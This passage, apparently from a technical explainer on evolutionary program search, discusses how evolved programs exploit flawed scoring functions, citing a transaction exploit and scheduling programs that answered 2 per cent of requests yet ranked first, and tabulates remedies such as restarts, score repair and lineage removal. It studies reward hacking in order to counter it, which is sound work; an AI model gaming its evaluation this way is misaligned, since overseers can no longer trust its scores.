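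Restarting the search loses all progress but also removes the exploit's whole lineage. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve usually restarted after repairing the evaluation function. Whether a restart would help without a repair depends on how easily the exploit arises. The top program used the transaction exploit in only 3 of 120 runs, so a new run would probably have avoided it. In a task about scheduling requests to language models, however, programs that answered 2 per cent of the requests ranked first in 22 of 120 runs. Researchers do not seem to have compared removal, rollback and restart in the same search, so the choice depends mainly on how far the exploit has spread.

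### Ratings needed and errors addressed

Remedies that need no new ratings can slow an exploit, avoid doubtful candidates or preserve alternatives. They cannot correct an error that all the models share, because they add no information about what people want. They are still worth using all the time for an operator with nine ratings every ten generations, because they leave those ratings free for finding errors and correcting the score.

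| Remedy | Human ratings needed | Error it addresses | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the score | Some at every update | Systematic error among current candidates | Error where nobody has rated anything |
| Co-evolve predictors | Some at every update | Wrong ranking of current candidates | Predictors that match a few ratings by luck |
| Use a lower bound or the lowest prediction | None beyond the training data | Overestimates on which the models disagree | Overestimates that all the models share |
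| Freeze a well-trained judge | Hundreds before the search | Errors visible in the training examples | Errors that only later candidates expose |
| Keep more parents | None | Lucky scores and rapid takeover | Inherited error, which builds up more slowly |
| Stop early and compare saved generations | A few dozen | Features that do harm only in excess | Exploits that do harm from the start |
| Preserve diversity | None | Takeover by a single lineage | Errors that affect every part of the archive |
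| Remove a lineage | One to find the exploit, a few to trace it | One exploit that has not yet taken over | The same exploit arising again under an unrepaired score |
| Repair the score and return to a saved population | Enough to identify a good population | One known exploit that has taken over | Exploits that nobody has found |
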